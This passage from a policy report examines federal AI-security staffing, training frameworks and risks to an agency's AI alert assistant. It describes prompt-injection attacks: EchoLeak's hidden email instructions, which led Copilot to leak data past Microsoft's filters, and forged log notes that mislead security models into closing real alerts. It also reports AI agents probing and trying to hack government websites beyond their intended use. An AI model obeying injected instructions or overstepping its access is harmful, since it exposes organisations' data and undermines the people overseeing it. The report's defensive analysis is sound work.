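Hiring can also be slow. Direct-hire authority partly addresses this by letting agencies skip some of the usual competitive steps when candidates are scarce, and OPM extended it to AI-related positions in December 2023. The IRS had used this authority to hire data scientists with AI skills, but an indefinite hiring freeze stopped it. When GAO reported in March 2026, the IRS was also subject to a government-wide limit of one new employee for every four who left.

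Some jobs also require a security clearance. A candidate from outside government may wait months for the background investigation, while a private company can offer a start date within weeks. Candidates who already have clearances avoid that wait, but defense contractors want them for the same reason.

Even with more money, the IRS would have trouble replacing the people it lost. Its officials expected the gaps to be hard to close because of how the terminations had happened, the new requirement to work in the office, and the loss of some former employees to other jobs. A specialist with several offers may reasonably doubt that a federal job will last. IRS officials said they would like to hire but had to rely on training their remaining staff, which GAO thought could close some of the gaps but not all.

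### Can agencies borrow expertise from the center?

A small agency might reasonably not hire its own testers if a central body could do the work. CAISI, which tests AI models for NIST, has the most relevant skills, but it had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, while the IRS and the Pentagon alone have about 500 AI use cases between them. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one evaluation of a popular model can help every agency that uses it. But someone still has to test what each agency connects to the model. Agencies may also learn less from CAISI's work now that it has stopped publishing its research.

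CISA has a stronger mandate because civilian agencies must follow its directives. But it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, before the June 2026 executive order gave it more work. It has also had trouble getting access to data scientists.

CISA also lost its most senior AI official. Lisa Einstein became its first chief AI officer in August 2024 and resigned in February 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, which lists the current officer as "Unknown." Someone may be doing the job, but another agency that needs help with its alert assistant wouldn't know whom to contact.

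A third possible source of help is the "Super Intelligence Force," a task force President Trump announced in October 2026. Gizmodo reported that he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. He can lead the task force without testing models himself, as long as he has people around him who can.

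The task force drew criticism almost immediately. The day after the announcement, Geller (2026), who covers federal cyber policy for Cybersecurity Dive, pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the project. A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussion of the task force still left CISA out. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle in its work with critical infrastructure operators, which run services such as power and water.

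The administration describes the force mainly as a coordinator. Trump said it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, and the force has promised to ensure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. A coordinating body needs fewer experts of its own because it can draw on those who work elsewhere, but that is a weaker defense when one of the main places to find them isn't visibly involved.

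The force's expertise may make little difference to an agency with an untested AI system, though. The force's announced job is to deal with organizations outside the government, so even if it had excellent red teamers, they might never look at the agency's alert assistant.

### How many testers would one agency need?

This rough calculation is only meant to illustrate the scale, and nobody has measured most of the numbers in it. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reports 129 use cases in the IRS inventory, slightly more than GAO's 126. Suppose an agency has 129 AI systems and assesses the security of each one twice a year, each assessment takes 15 person-days, and a full-time tester works 220 days a year.

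129 × 15 × 2 = 3,870 person-days, and 3,870 ÷ 220 = 17.6, or about 18 full-time staff.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 18 |
| 126 systems, GAO's count for the IRS | 17 |
| Only the 49 use cases the IRS had in operation in June 2025 | 7 |
| 30 days per assessment | 35 |
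| Four assessments a year | 35 |
| Testers spend half their time on other work | 35 |
| 30 days twice a year for the 20 riskiest systems, three days once a year for the other 109 | 7 |

The staffing estimate depends much less on the exact size of the inventory than on the length and frequency of the assessments, either of which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Fifteen days may be too few, since two testers who spend three weeks on one system use 30 working days between them. Twice a year may not be often enough if the vendor changes the model every few months. If both numbers double, the agency needs 70 people. Staffing needs could fall if several systems run on the same model and share some of the testing, or if automated attack tools shorten each assessment.

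Eighteen people is not many for a large agency. The IRS research unit alone lost more than three times that number of employees who worked on AI. But at one hire for every four departures, an agency would have to lose 72 employees before it could hire 18 testers, even if every new hire were a tester.

The last row of the table is probably closest to what a sensible agency would do. A chatbot that answers employees' questions about their benefits needs less scrutiny than a system that can close security alerts. Concentrating on the 20 riskiest systems cuts the team from 18 people to seven, but choosing those 20 well takes much of the same expertise as testing them.

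## What does federal training teach about securing AI?

An agency that can't hire people to test its AI has to train its current staff, as IRS officials told GAO they would. Federal frameworks now describe much of what those staff need to learn, but few rules require anyone to learn it. NIST's framework for cybersecurity jobs has no work role for securing AI. The Defense Department (DoD) has a role that includes attacking AI systems, but the people in it don't have to qualify until February 2028.

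### How a work role shapes what people learn

NIST publishes its standard work roles in the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, which private employers, colleges and training companies also use.

Suppose the agency with the alert assistant wants to hire someone to find weaknesses in its systems. Its personnel office picks the vulnerability analysis role and copies the main tasks into the job announcement. The University of the Philippines' *NICE Framework v2.2.0* lists 96 statements of tasks, knowledge and skills for this role, which has the federal job code 541. Training companies have designed their courses and exams around the same statements, and a training manager looks for courses that match the role. If attacking a language model isn't one of the tasks, the announcement probably won't mention it, and the new analyst could finish all her training without trying it.

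An analyst could still learn about AI security through CISA's training catalog, which includes an online, instructor-led course on AI security risks and "prompt hacking." The course materials follow statements in the NICE Framework. But an analyst with little time for training will usually take the courses her job requires first.

### AI security in the NICE Framework

NICE covers AI security in a "competency area," a group of related knowledge and skill statements that people in many jobs might need. Unlike a work role, a competency area has no tasks. A course designer can use it to decide what learners should know about attacks on AI, but it doesn't assign anyone to attack the alert assistant.

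NIST created the AI Security area in March 2024 with only a title, an identifier and a description. It added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements on December 3, 2025, according to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025). For the 21 months in between, a college that wanted to follow the framework had little more than a description to work from.

The description also changed. The earlier wording, which CISA reproduces, was about securing AI "against cyberattacks," containing it, and countering its malicious use. The new wording is about understanding AI systems and using them securely to get the benefits while reducing the risks. The content may not be weaker, since the same release supplied all 90 statements. But a training manager who reads only the new description could reasonably think that a course on using chatbots safely covers the whole area.

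NIST also planned to add AI to the work roles. In June 2025, Karen Wetzel, who leads the framework, wrote in NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* that the competency area would hold a "broad, basic set" of statements. Existing and new roles would then cover both securing AI and using it in security work.

The roles added to the NICE Framework so far don't cover AI security. The latest version appears to be NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (April 28, 2026). Its one new role is in managing supply chain risk, a role that could help an agency check where a model came from. NIST had also proposed roles in risk management and in running training programs, but none in AI security. An AI security role may follow, since the National Science Foundation (NSF) has drafted definitions of AI work roles in cybersecurity.

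### The Defense Department's AI tester

The Defense Department has its own framework, with more than 70 work roles. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive*, a set of slides from the department's CIO office, lists five roles specific to AI, all in the Data/AI group rather than the cybersecurity group (Isnor, 2026). Version 5.1 of the framework took effect in July 2025. The department expected to publish version 5.2 in May 2026 with two new roles, neither specific to AI.

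DoD's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* describes the role closest to that of the person who would test the alert assistant. Its 24 core tasks include testing AI tools "against adversarial attacks in operationally realistic environments," running statistical tests, and building assurance cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for its intended use. The specialist also needs the skill to decide how much testing a system requires. These requirements cover much of the tester's job, but reviewing an AI system's architecture for security gaps, which is close to where the alert assistant's tester would begin, is only an additional task.

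According to DoD's listing, only the AI tester's role includes the task of testing AI against attacks. Even the red team specialist, a role the department added in version 5.1, doesn't have it. The framework therefore separates people who attack networks from people who attack AI. Like everyone in the framework, the AI tester must know the basics of cybersecurity, but that is far less than a red teamer's experience. A manager could put both people on one team, although the role descriptions don't require it.

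### When AI staff have to qualify

The Defense Department's Manual 8140.03, signed in February 2023, sets the rules for qualifying its cyber workforce. An employee first earns a foundational qualification by showing knowledge through an approved certificate, degree or training course. She then earns a residential qualification by showing on the job that she can do the work. After that, she needs 20 hours of professional development a year.

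The deadline for the foundational qualification depends on the group. The dates below combine Isnor's slides with DoD CIO's *DoD 8140 Implementation Timelines*.

| Group of work roles | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | February 15, 2025 |
| IT, and support roles such as managers, lawyers and trainers | February 15, 2026 |
| Cyber effects, which includes red team specialists | February 15, 2027 |
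| Data/AI, and software engineering | February 15, 2028 |

Cybersecurity staff had two years from the signing of the manual, and AI staff have five. The official list of accepted qualifications doesn't yet cover AI staff. Version 2.1, from September 2025, applies only to the cybersecurity, IT and support groups, according to DoW CIO's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025). The 214 approved government courses in Isnor's slides are all for those three groups. In March 2025 DoD approved the collection of possible qualifications for AI roles, but it still had to validate them before publishing a list.

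The military services can still train their AI testers, and some may be doing so. But someone can work as an AI test specialist today without having passed any course or exam the department has approved for the role.

The first requirement to come due will also test knowledge. A multiple-choice exam can check whether a tester knows what prompt injection is, but not whether she would find the one email in 40 that makes the assistant close a real alert. The on-the-job qualification could test that if supervisors set a realistic task, but under the department's tentative schedule, its components will first report those results for AI roles in January 2029.

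### Three different things called AI training

General AI literacy training teaches every employee basic precautions, such as keeping confidential files out of an AI alert assistant. A course on AI tools teaches an analyst when to overrule the assistant. In exercises on attacking and defending models, trainees write and revise their own attacks, then try to stop them.

A course title such as "AI for cybersecurity professionals" could mean any of these, and so could a survey answer. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of security professionals by ISC2, a membership body that also sells certificates. In that survey, 41 percent named AI as a skills need on their team, the most for any subject. The answer doesn't distinguish between needing help with using AI and needing help with protecting it.

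The broadest federal offerings are mostly about AI in general. OPM's AI competencies are a list of abilities that agencies can look for when they fill AI-related jobs, not a course. GSA's AI training series has had separate tracks for leaders, buyers and technical staff. A buyer who learns there to ask for the right to run attack tests makes those tests possible, but the agency still needs someone who can run them.

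### Scholarships and college programs

The government's main cybersecurity scholarship program, NSF's CyberCorps, is changing to include AI and became the CyberAI Scholarship for Service in 2026. It pays for students' degrees in return for government service. Colleges can also have their AI courses validated under a National Security Agency (NSA) program. Blair Taylor of Towson University, who helps lead that work, described its two programs of study at a NIST webinar in July 2026. One covers securing AI, and the other covers using AI for cybersecurity.

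| | Security of AI | AI for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared foundations | Cybersecurity, IT systems, scripting, AI law and ethics, AI, machine learning, math | The same |
| Core units | Computer science, advanced math, machine learning algorithms, deep learning, securing the AI lifecycle, adversarial learning | Basic networking, network defense, AI for security assessment |
| One optional unit | Choosing and evaluating models, or managing AI risk | Defensive or offensive uses of AI |
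| Colleges validated | 3 | 10 |

Old Dominion University has both, so 12 colleges take part in total. The 10-to-3 ratio is some of the clearest evidence that training in using AI is ahead of training in securing it, although the numbers are small and count colleges rather than students.

This doesn't necessarily mean that colleges think securing AI is less important. The program on securing AI has twice as many core units, including advanced math and deep learning. Two of the three core units in the AI for cybersecurity program are close to what NSA-approved cyber defense programs already teach, so a college with one of those can add AI for cybersecurity fairly easily. According to the slides, a program's rigor will also influence which one students choose. If the harder program attracts fewer colleges and students, agencies will keep getting more graduates who can use AI than who can attack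 it.

A graduate of the security program should understand why attacks on models work, but it is less certain how much practice she has had. The units are groups of topics and learning outcomes, so one college could teach adversarial learning with a semester of lab work and another mainly with lectures.

### What this training would do for the alert assistant

| What the agency needs someone to do | Where they could learn it | What's missing |
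|---|---|---|
| Check the assistant's summaries | College program in AI for cybersecurity | Little, for an experienced analyst |
| Restrict its permissions | Ordinary cybersecurity training | Practice in judging which permissions are dangerous together |
| Trace how outside text reaches the model | Security architecture training | Only an additional task in DoD's AI testing role |
| Attack it with hidden instructions | College program in securing AI, or the prompt-hacking course in CISA's catalog | No NICE work role, and no DoD-approved course for the AI testing role |
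| Measure the attack success rate | Statistics training, ideally with machine learning | People who have also attacked models |

Current staff could readily do the first two jobs. For the rest, an agency would have to put together its own training, perhaps by sending a penetration tester to the prompt-hacking course and pairing her with a statistician. A large agency could do this, but a small one might not know that its staff need the training.

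### Whether the training works

The published numbers mostly count courses, certificates and colleges. Neither Isnor's slides nor Taylor's include test scores from before and after a course, so they can't show how much better federal staff become at securing AI. A rise in the number of qualified people wouldn't show this either, since an employee can earn the foundational qualification without carrying out any attack.

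Surveys of employers have the same limitation. Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) reports that the training company SANS found 54 percent of organizations had AI security policies, but only 38 percent provided comprehensive AI security training. Not all of those organizations are federal, and each decided for itself what "comprehensive" meant.

Some defense officials would rather test ability directly. Mark Gorak, a senior official in the Pentagon's CIO office, said he would put job candidates in a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attack and defense, to "see what capabilities they can actually deliver." GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Push for AI-Enabled Cyber Workforce to Counter Threats* reports the remark from a discussion that was mostly about using AI, but the same approach would work for testing whether candidates can secure AI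 systems.

To find out whether a course works, an agency would need a comparison group. Suppose 40 security employees each attack a copy of the alert assistant that has ten known weaknesses, and find two on average. Half of them, chosen at random, take a course. A month later, all 40 attack another copy that has ten different weaknesses. The trained group finds five on average, and the untrained group finds three because its members have already practiced once.

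(5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2

The course taught people to find two more weaknesses, but without the untrained group for comparison, the agency would have credited it with three. The agency should also repeat the test six months later on a newer model, because trainees who only memorized attacks on the older model will do worse than those who learned to invent new ones.

### A separate specialty, or part of every security job?

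A 2024 NIST poster described plans to make the security of AI systems a competency area, so that people in many jobs could learn it (Prebil, 2024). The Defense Department instead gave the work of attacking AI to one role.

In *The Convergence of AI-Cybersecurity in Education, Workforce Development, and Campus Infrastructure*, a working group of the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center (ATARC) makes the broadest argument for teaching everyone. Keith Clement, the group's academic chair, summarizes the paper in Nextgov/FCW's *Why the convergence of AI and cybersecurity must be a top priority*. The group argues that skills combining AI and cybersecurity are no longer only for specialists, and it wants schools to teach them from pre-kindergarten to the PhD. At agencies, Clement would extend basic training to buyers, program managers, engineers and frontline staff, since all of them will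 work with AI systems.

Clement is right about buyers, who have had trouble writing AI contracts. But the failures he cites from the paper are employees who typed company secrets into ChatGPT and lawyers who relied on invented cases. Those are mistakes in using AI that basic literacy training might have prevented. They are weak evidence that program managers need to know how to attack a model or could learn to do it well.

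The argument is stronger for people who already work in security. The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of companies led by Cisco, lists recognizing and responding to prompt injection among the new skills for analysts who handle alerts, according to Network World's *AI agents are reshaping the threat landscape, shifting IT skills requirements*. A specialist who visits twice a year will probably never see the hidden text in an email that an analyst could notice and report the same day.

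Employers increasingly want security staff who know about AI. The consortium found that 28.5 percent of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries required AI skills in the six months to March 2026, up from 14.2 percent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026). Network World also cites a consortium figure of 78 percent of cybersecurity jobs, which must measure something else. Both figures count skills in using AI together with skills in securing it. But more than half of the security leaders in a Cisco survey named securing autonomous AI as the top skill for entry-level workers by 2030, which suggests they expect it to become an ordinary part of the job.

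The main argument for specialists is that securing AI takes deep knowledge. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) describes weaknesses at every stage of an AI system's life, and learning to find them all takes far longer than learning to recognize a suspicious email.

If an agency gave 88 security employees the Defense Department's 20 hours of professional development a year and spent all of it on practice in attacking AI, each would get two and a half days. The same 1,760 hours would let one person practice for a year of 220 eight-hour days. The 88 employees would be better at noticing attacks in their daily work. I expect the one specialist would be much better at finding a weakness that nobody had seen before, but the agency would lose that expertise if the specialist resigned.

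SANS found that employers are also adding specialist jobs, such as AI security engineer, and that demand for people in new specialist roles more than doubled in a year. But employers don't yet agree on what these jobs involve. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, said a bank still describes them very differently from a hospital, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026). ISC2 is developing an AI security certificate and hopes to finish its first guides for employers by spring 2027. Until then, an agency that advertises for an "AI security specialist" may get applicants with very different abilities.

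ISC2, SANS and several of the consortium's members sell training or certificates, so they gain whichever side wins. Job postings show what employers want, but they don't show whether specialists find more weaknesses than well-trained generalists do.

The two approaches are mostly compatible. Every security employee can learn to recognize a prompt injection and restrict an assistant's permissions, while a small group tests systems by attacking them. The approaches differ on who should be in that group, and the answer depends on how quickly an experienced penetration tester can learn to attack language models. If 20 hours is enough, the Defense Department could add the task to its red team role, and NIST could add it to vulnerability analysis. If it takes a year, agencies need a separate job with its own training and practice time.

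## What new risks follow when agencies deploy AI they cannot assure?

An agency that can't test an AI system well may deploy it anyway, without knowing which attacks would work against it. Public evidence of resulting harm at federal agencies is limited. In the clearest federal incident, an official put sensitive documents into a public chatbot, which ordinary rules could have prevented. Evidence for the risks that take more expertise to prevent comes mainly from flaws in commercial products and from laboratory tests.

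The table orders the problems roughly by the strength of the evidence that each one happens, strongest first. The order does not reflect how much damage each problem could do.

| Risk | What the agency's staff may not know how to do | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data in unapproved tools | Tell which tools keep or share what users enter | Incident at a federal agency |
| Hidden instructions in emails or documents | Trace how outsiders' text reaches the model | Flaw in a commercial product |
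| Agents with excessive permissions | Spot permissions that are dangerous together | Case outside government |
| Compromised components | Check what an add-on or model does before using it | Malicious add-ons in a public marketplace |
| A defensive tool that misses an attack | Attack the tool with realistic records | Laboratory demonstration |
| Untested model updates | Repeat the attacks after each change | Plausible, but undocumented |

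### Incidents at federal agencies: sensitive files in ChatGPT

In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "For Official Use Only," according to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*. At the time, DHS blocked most of its employees from using ChatGPT. Coyer reports in *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives* that CISA confirmed Gottumukkala had used it for work under a temporary exception to the agency's block.

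The uploads reportedly set off several security warnings, and DHS reviewed whether they had exposed anything. No public account shows that an outsider obtained the documents, so the known harm is that sensitive files left the government's control. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala in February to ask for the review's findings and the limits on the exception. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

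Ordinary policy could have prevented this. DHS already had a block, and whoever granted the exception could have barred marked documents without understanding adversarial machine learning. The case is therefore weak evidence that agencies can't secure their AI systems, though it is embarrassing because Gottumukkala ran the agency that helps others defend their networks.

Blocking public chatbots also has limits. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in or run security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. One security chief said employees had forwarded work data to private email accounts to put it into ChatGPT. An agency that blocks public chatbots without offering an approved one may push staff toward tools that set off no warnings.

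Other federal incidents in 2026 involved AI that the agencies hadn't deployed. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had used several government websites in unexpected ways. Outside researchers also found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). The department found no effect on its website or databases. These incidents tested federal websites' defenses against outside AI, so they provide little evidence of how well agencies secure their own AI. Testing also takes skill. In 2026, misconfigured AI security tests reached real organizations, and the AI companies learned only afterward what their agents had done, according to DT Next's *OpenAI’s Systems Meddled With US Government Sites After Going Rogue*.

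### Flaws in commercial products: EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in an office suite that many agencies use. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how it worked. An attacker sent an employee an email that looked like normal business but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal files. Copilot followed the instructions and put sensitive information in its answer in a way that made the employee's software send it to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything.

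The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of permitted websites. They showed that the attack could extract confidential data, but Microsoft knew of no case in which anyone had used it against a customer. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

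Ordinary policy would have done little here. Anti-phishing training teaches employees not to click, and this attack needed no click. An agency couldn't have patched the flaw either, because according to GCVE, a public catalog of software flaws, it was in a service that only Microsoft hosts. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the discovery, and told the public in June. Before the fix, an agency could protect itself only by limiting what Copilot could read.

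It is less clear whether agency expertise would have helped. Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to controls in NIST's existing catalog, such as least privilege and limits on where information may flow, so agencies already had the right written principles. A skilled reviewer could have noticed that Copilot was reading email from strangers together with confidential files, and asked whether it needed to. But most of the missing assurance was Microsoft's responsibility, and the reviewer probably wouldn't have found the whole attack, which got past defenses Microsoft had built to stop such attacks.

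As part of the fix, Microsoft reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Agencies have to decide whether the added protection is worth losing some useful answers.

EchoLeak was one of several similar flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed in July, though that one needed a click. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another flaw that could reveal information and again required no action from customers. In 2025, researchers showed that a hidden message in an email could make ChatGPT's research tool send out data from a connected Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a security team watching its own network might not have seen it.

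### Cases outside government: permissions and add-ons

A red teamer told Thurner and colleagues about a misconfigured Copilot that gave access to sensitive information, including every employee's salary. Someone had let Copilot read too much data, so no attacker had to trick the model.

An AI system can easily end up with too much access when nobody has worked out what it needs. A program office in a hurry may give an agent a whole shared drive because choosing the right folders takes longer. FedTech's *AI Expands the Cyber Risk Surface, and Governance is Crucial* reports that nearly 70 percent of organizations give software accounts more access than a person in the same role. That figure covers organizations in general and many kinds of accounts besides AI agents. Excess access is riskier for an agent than for most people because a single email from an outsider may be enough to trick the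 agent into using it. MeriTalk reports that Jennifer Franks of GAO has recommended giving agents narrow access that expires.

FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment the Washington think tank sent to NIST, argues that most agent failures are "authority failures," in which the agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do. FDD gives no count of failures to support "most." If it is right, agencies are in a somewhat better position than the shortage of AI testers suggests, because ordinary administrators can remove permissions. Agencies may still need a specialist to notice when two permissions that are harmless separately are dangerous together.

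Attackers can also get in through add-ons. In February 2026, the security company Koi examined about 10,700 add-ons for AI agents in an open-source marketplace called ClawHub and found that 824 of them, or 7.7 percent, were malicious, according to FDD. The malicious add-ons secretly gave their creators access to whatever the agent could reach. If an employee installed one to save time, her agency would lose much of the protection it had gained by checking the model itself.

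An agency can prevent most of this with an ordinary rule against unapproved add-ons. But it needs expertise to approve one, because an add-on can include harmful plain-language instructions that a malware scanner won't flag. FDD doesn't name any federal victims of these add-ons.

### Laboratory demonstrations: a defensive tool that misses the attack

An AI defense tool can miss an attack even when nobody is trying to fool it. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack, and had AI agents investigate 1,247 of the resulting alerts. They compared five common ways of organizing an agent's work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best design dismissed 40.4 percent of the 225 alerts that came from the attack, and the worst dismissed 70.2 percent.

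The agents often took an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, where a careful analyst would check whether the search itself was right. When the agents' searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts.

These results are less alarming than they first look. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker scanning a website for weaknesses, which is much less serious than breaking in. The best design still passed about 134 of the 225 alerts to an analyst, who might have needed only one to discover the campaign. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. But the gap between 40 and 70 percent came entirely from how the developers organized the agent. An agency choosing between two products built on the same model would need to test both to find out which performs better.

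Security logs include text that outsiders choose, so an attacker can use a single request to attack a website and send a message to the AI that reads the logs. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this by adding such messages to artificial log entries and giving them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Attack and task | No defense | Model told that log text is untrusted | The same, with answers limited to fixed choices |
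|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of authority, labeling entries | 68% | 15% | 33% |
| Forged formatting, writing summaries | 96% | 75% | 38% |

The percentages are the share of malicious entries for which the attack worked. For labeling, limiting the model's answers seems to have weakened the defense, so an agency can't assume that each extra safeguard helps. The corrupted summaries are also hard to detect because they usually omitted the attack or played it down instead of describing it as "benign", so a monitor that searched only for that word would have missed nearly all of them.

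Pandey and Bhujang's experiment is good evidence that the attack is possible and that someone needs to test for it. But they used one older model, simple defenses and no real logs, and their attackers had only one try at each entry. Their rates therefore don't apply to current products or show how often an agency's own assistant would fail.

### Plausible harms that nobody has documented

There seems to be no public case of a federal agency missing an intrusion because someone had misled its AI tool, or suffering a breach because a vendor's update had weakened the tool. However, former officials and security experts warn that old systems, contractors and agencies' own AI adoption could open paths into government networks, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*.

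An agency that doesn't repeat its test attacks after a model update is relying on old results, which can overstate or understate the risk. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulation based on earlier research. It predicted that blunt commands to ignore previous instructions would work 92 percent of the time against an undefended model labeling entries, but they never worked against the real model. The simulation also underestimated how well forged formatting survived some defenses, so an agency that relied on the older research would have prepared for the wrong attack.

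Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said his agency uses only specific models so that it can trust what they will produce (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This restriction should make changes easier to notice, but someone still has to check whether a change matters.

The lack of documented cases is hard to interpret. A successful attack on an alert assistant leaves behind a closed alert, which an agency with poor monitoring may never review. But there would also be no documented cases if attackers hadn't tried, since stolen passwords still work. The lack of cases is therefore not evidence of hidden breaches.

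### How an attack on the alert assistant could play out

Suppose the hypothetical agency has let its assistant close low-priority alerts, and an attacker has found an unpatched flaw in the agency's public website.

| What happens | Where a skilled reviewer could stop it |
|---|---|
| The agency approves the assistant after checking its passwords, encryption and accuracy on old phishing emails | She asks for attack tests that use log text as well as email |
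| The attacker probes the website, and his requests include a false note from the security team | She has the developers separate outsiders' text from the assistant's instructions, which lowers the risk without removing it |
| The assistant believes the note and describes the probe as an approved test | She requires it to cite a trusted record, such as the testing schedule, before it calls anything harmless |
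| The assistant closes the alert | She refuses it permission to close alerts that contain outsiders' text |
| No analyst sees the alert, and the attacker breaks in through the website | She has arranged for people to check a sample of closed alerts |
| The attacker copies personnel records, and the agency learns of the theft weeks later from someone else | She can only help investigators work out what happened, if the agency kept the original logs |

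The attack is easiest to stop at the step in the fourth row, where an administrator can remove the permission in minutes once someone tells her it is dangerous. Stopping it earlier takes more skill, because a tester has to recognize that an attacker can write log text. After the alert closes, the agency depends partly on luck to stop the attack.

The agency could also have stopped the break-in by patching its website, which required no AI expertise. The assistant's failure meant the agency got no warning that someone was exploiting the flaw in the website, but it didn't create that flaw.

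### Whether a person can catch the mistake

Agencies often respond to these worries by keeping a "human in the loop," a person who reviews what the AI proposes. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that this was "untenable" because cuts had left his department without the staff or contract support for it. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, according to Will.

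A rough calculation shows why he might think so. Suppose the alert assistant handles 4,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs one minute to review each. Reviewing them all would take 67 hours a day, or more than eight people working full time. If analysts review only the 18 percent that the assistant flags as suspicious, the work falls to 12 hours, but the other 3,280 alerts close without anyone reading them.

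Checking a random 5 percent of the closed alerts would add 164 reviews, or less than three hours of work. If an attack caused 20 wrongly closed alerts, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. If the analyst recognizes only half of the wrongly closed alerts she reviews, the chance of catching the attack falls to about 40 percent. At the same recognition rate, the chance of catching an attack that caused a single wrongly closed alert is 2.5 percent.

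Research on automation suggests that reviewers may miss errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems the machine didn't flag. An analyst makes the first error by approving the assistant's false summary, and the second by never looking for the missing alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

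The security staff in Thurner and colleagues' study rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models, above false statements. A few admitted they didn't always check the output. One manager said that after the tool works well for a while, someone skips a review because that is easier, and skipping becomes a habit. Others blamed time pressure, fatigue and lack of expertise. Most participants worked in Europe and all had volunteered, so their views may not match those of federal analysts. The study also recorded their fears rather than how often they made mistakes.

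Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot the errors, which is a problem for agencies that hope AI will let junior staff do more. Many also wanted the models to give reasons for their conclusions, but a wrong answer with a fluent explanation can be more convincing than a wrong answer alone. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking them is much easier than doing the task. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance. But an analyst who first judges every alert herself saves little time, so an understaffed agency is unlikely to use this method for more than a few alerts.

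Most participants wanted assistants to lean toward false alarms, since a person can discard a false alarm but may never see a missed attack. That preference is sensible, but it gives reviewers more to read, and Rojas's department has fewer reviewers.

A second AI might be able to do the reviewing. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, an agent that checked its own conclusions corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones. The researchers then built a system in which separate agents investigated, challenged the conclusion and made the final decision. It missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5 to 14 percent for the other designs. The result is promising, but it comes from one recorded attack, in a test that the system's designers built themselves. Nobody fed the agents false notes during the test, and a note that fools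 one model might fool all of them.

Rojas would remove the human reviewer only where an AI agent has "minimal privileges, minimal role" and the agency has analyzed its networks, isolated the exposed ones and manages risk well. He believes his department has the isolation it needs. These are good conditions, but meeting them also takes skilled people. An agency that drops human review because it is short of staff needs better assurance to compensate, and the same shortage may keep it from providing that assurance. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event, favored keeping people in the loop.

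Human review still helps when an action is rare and hard to undo. A person can carefully consider three account lockouts a day, but not 4,000 alerts.

### The case for fixing the basics first

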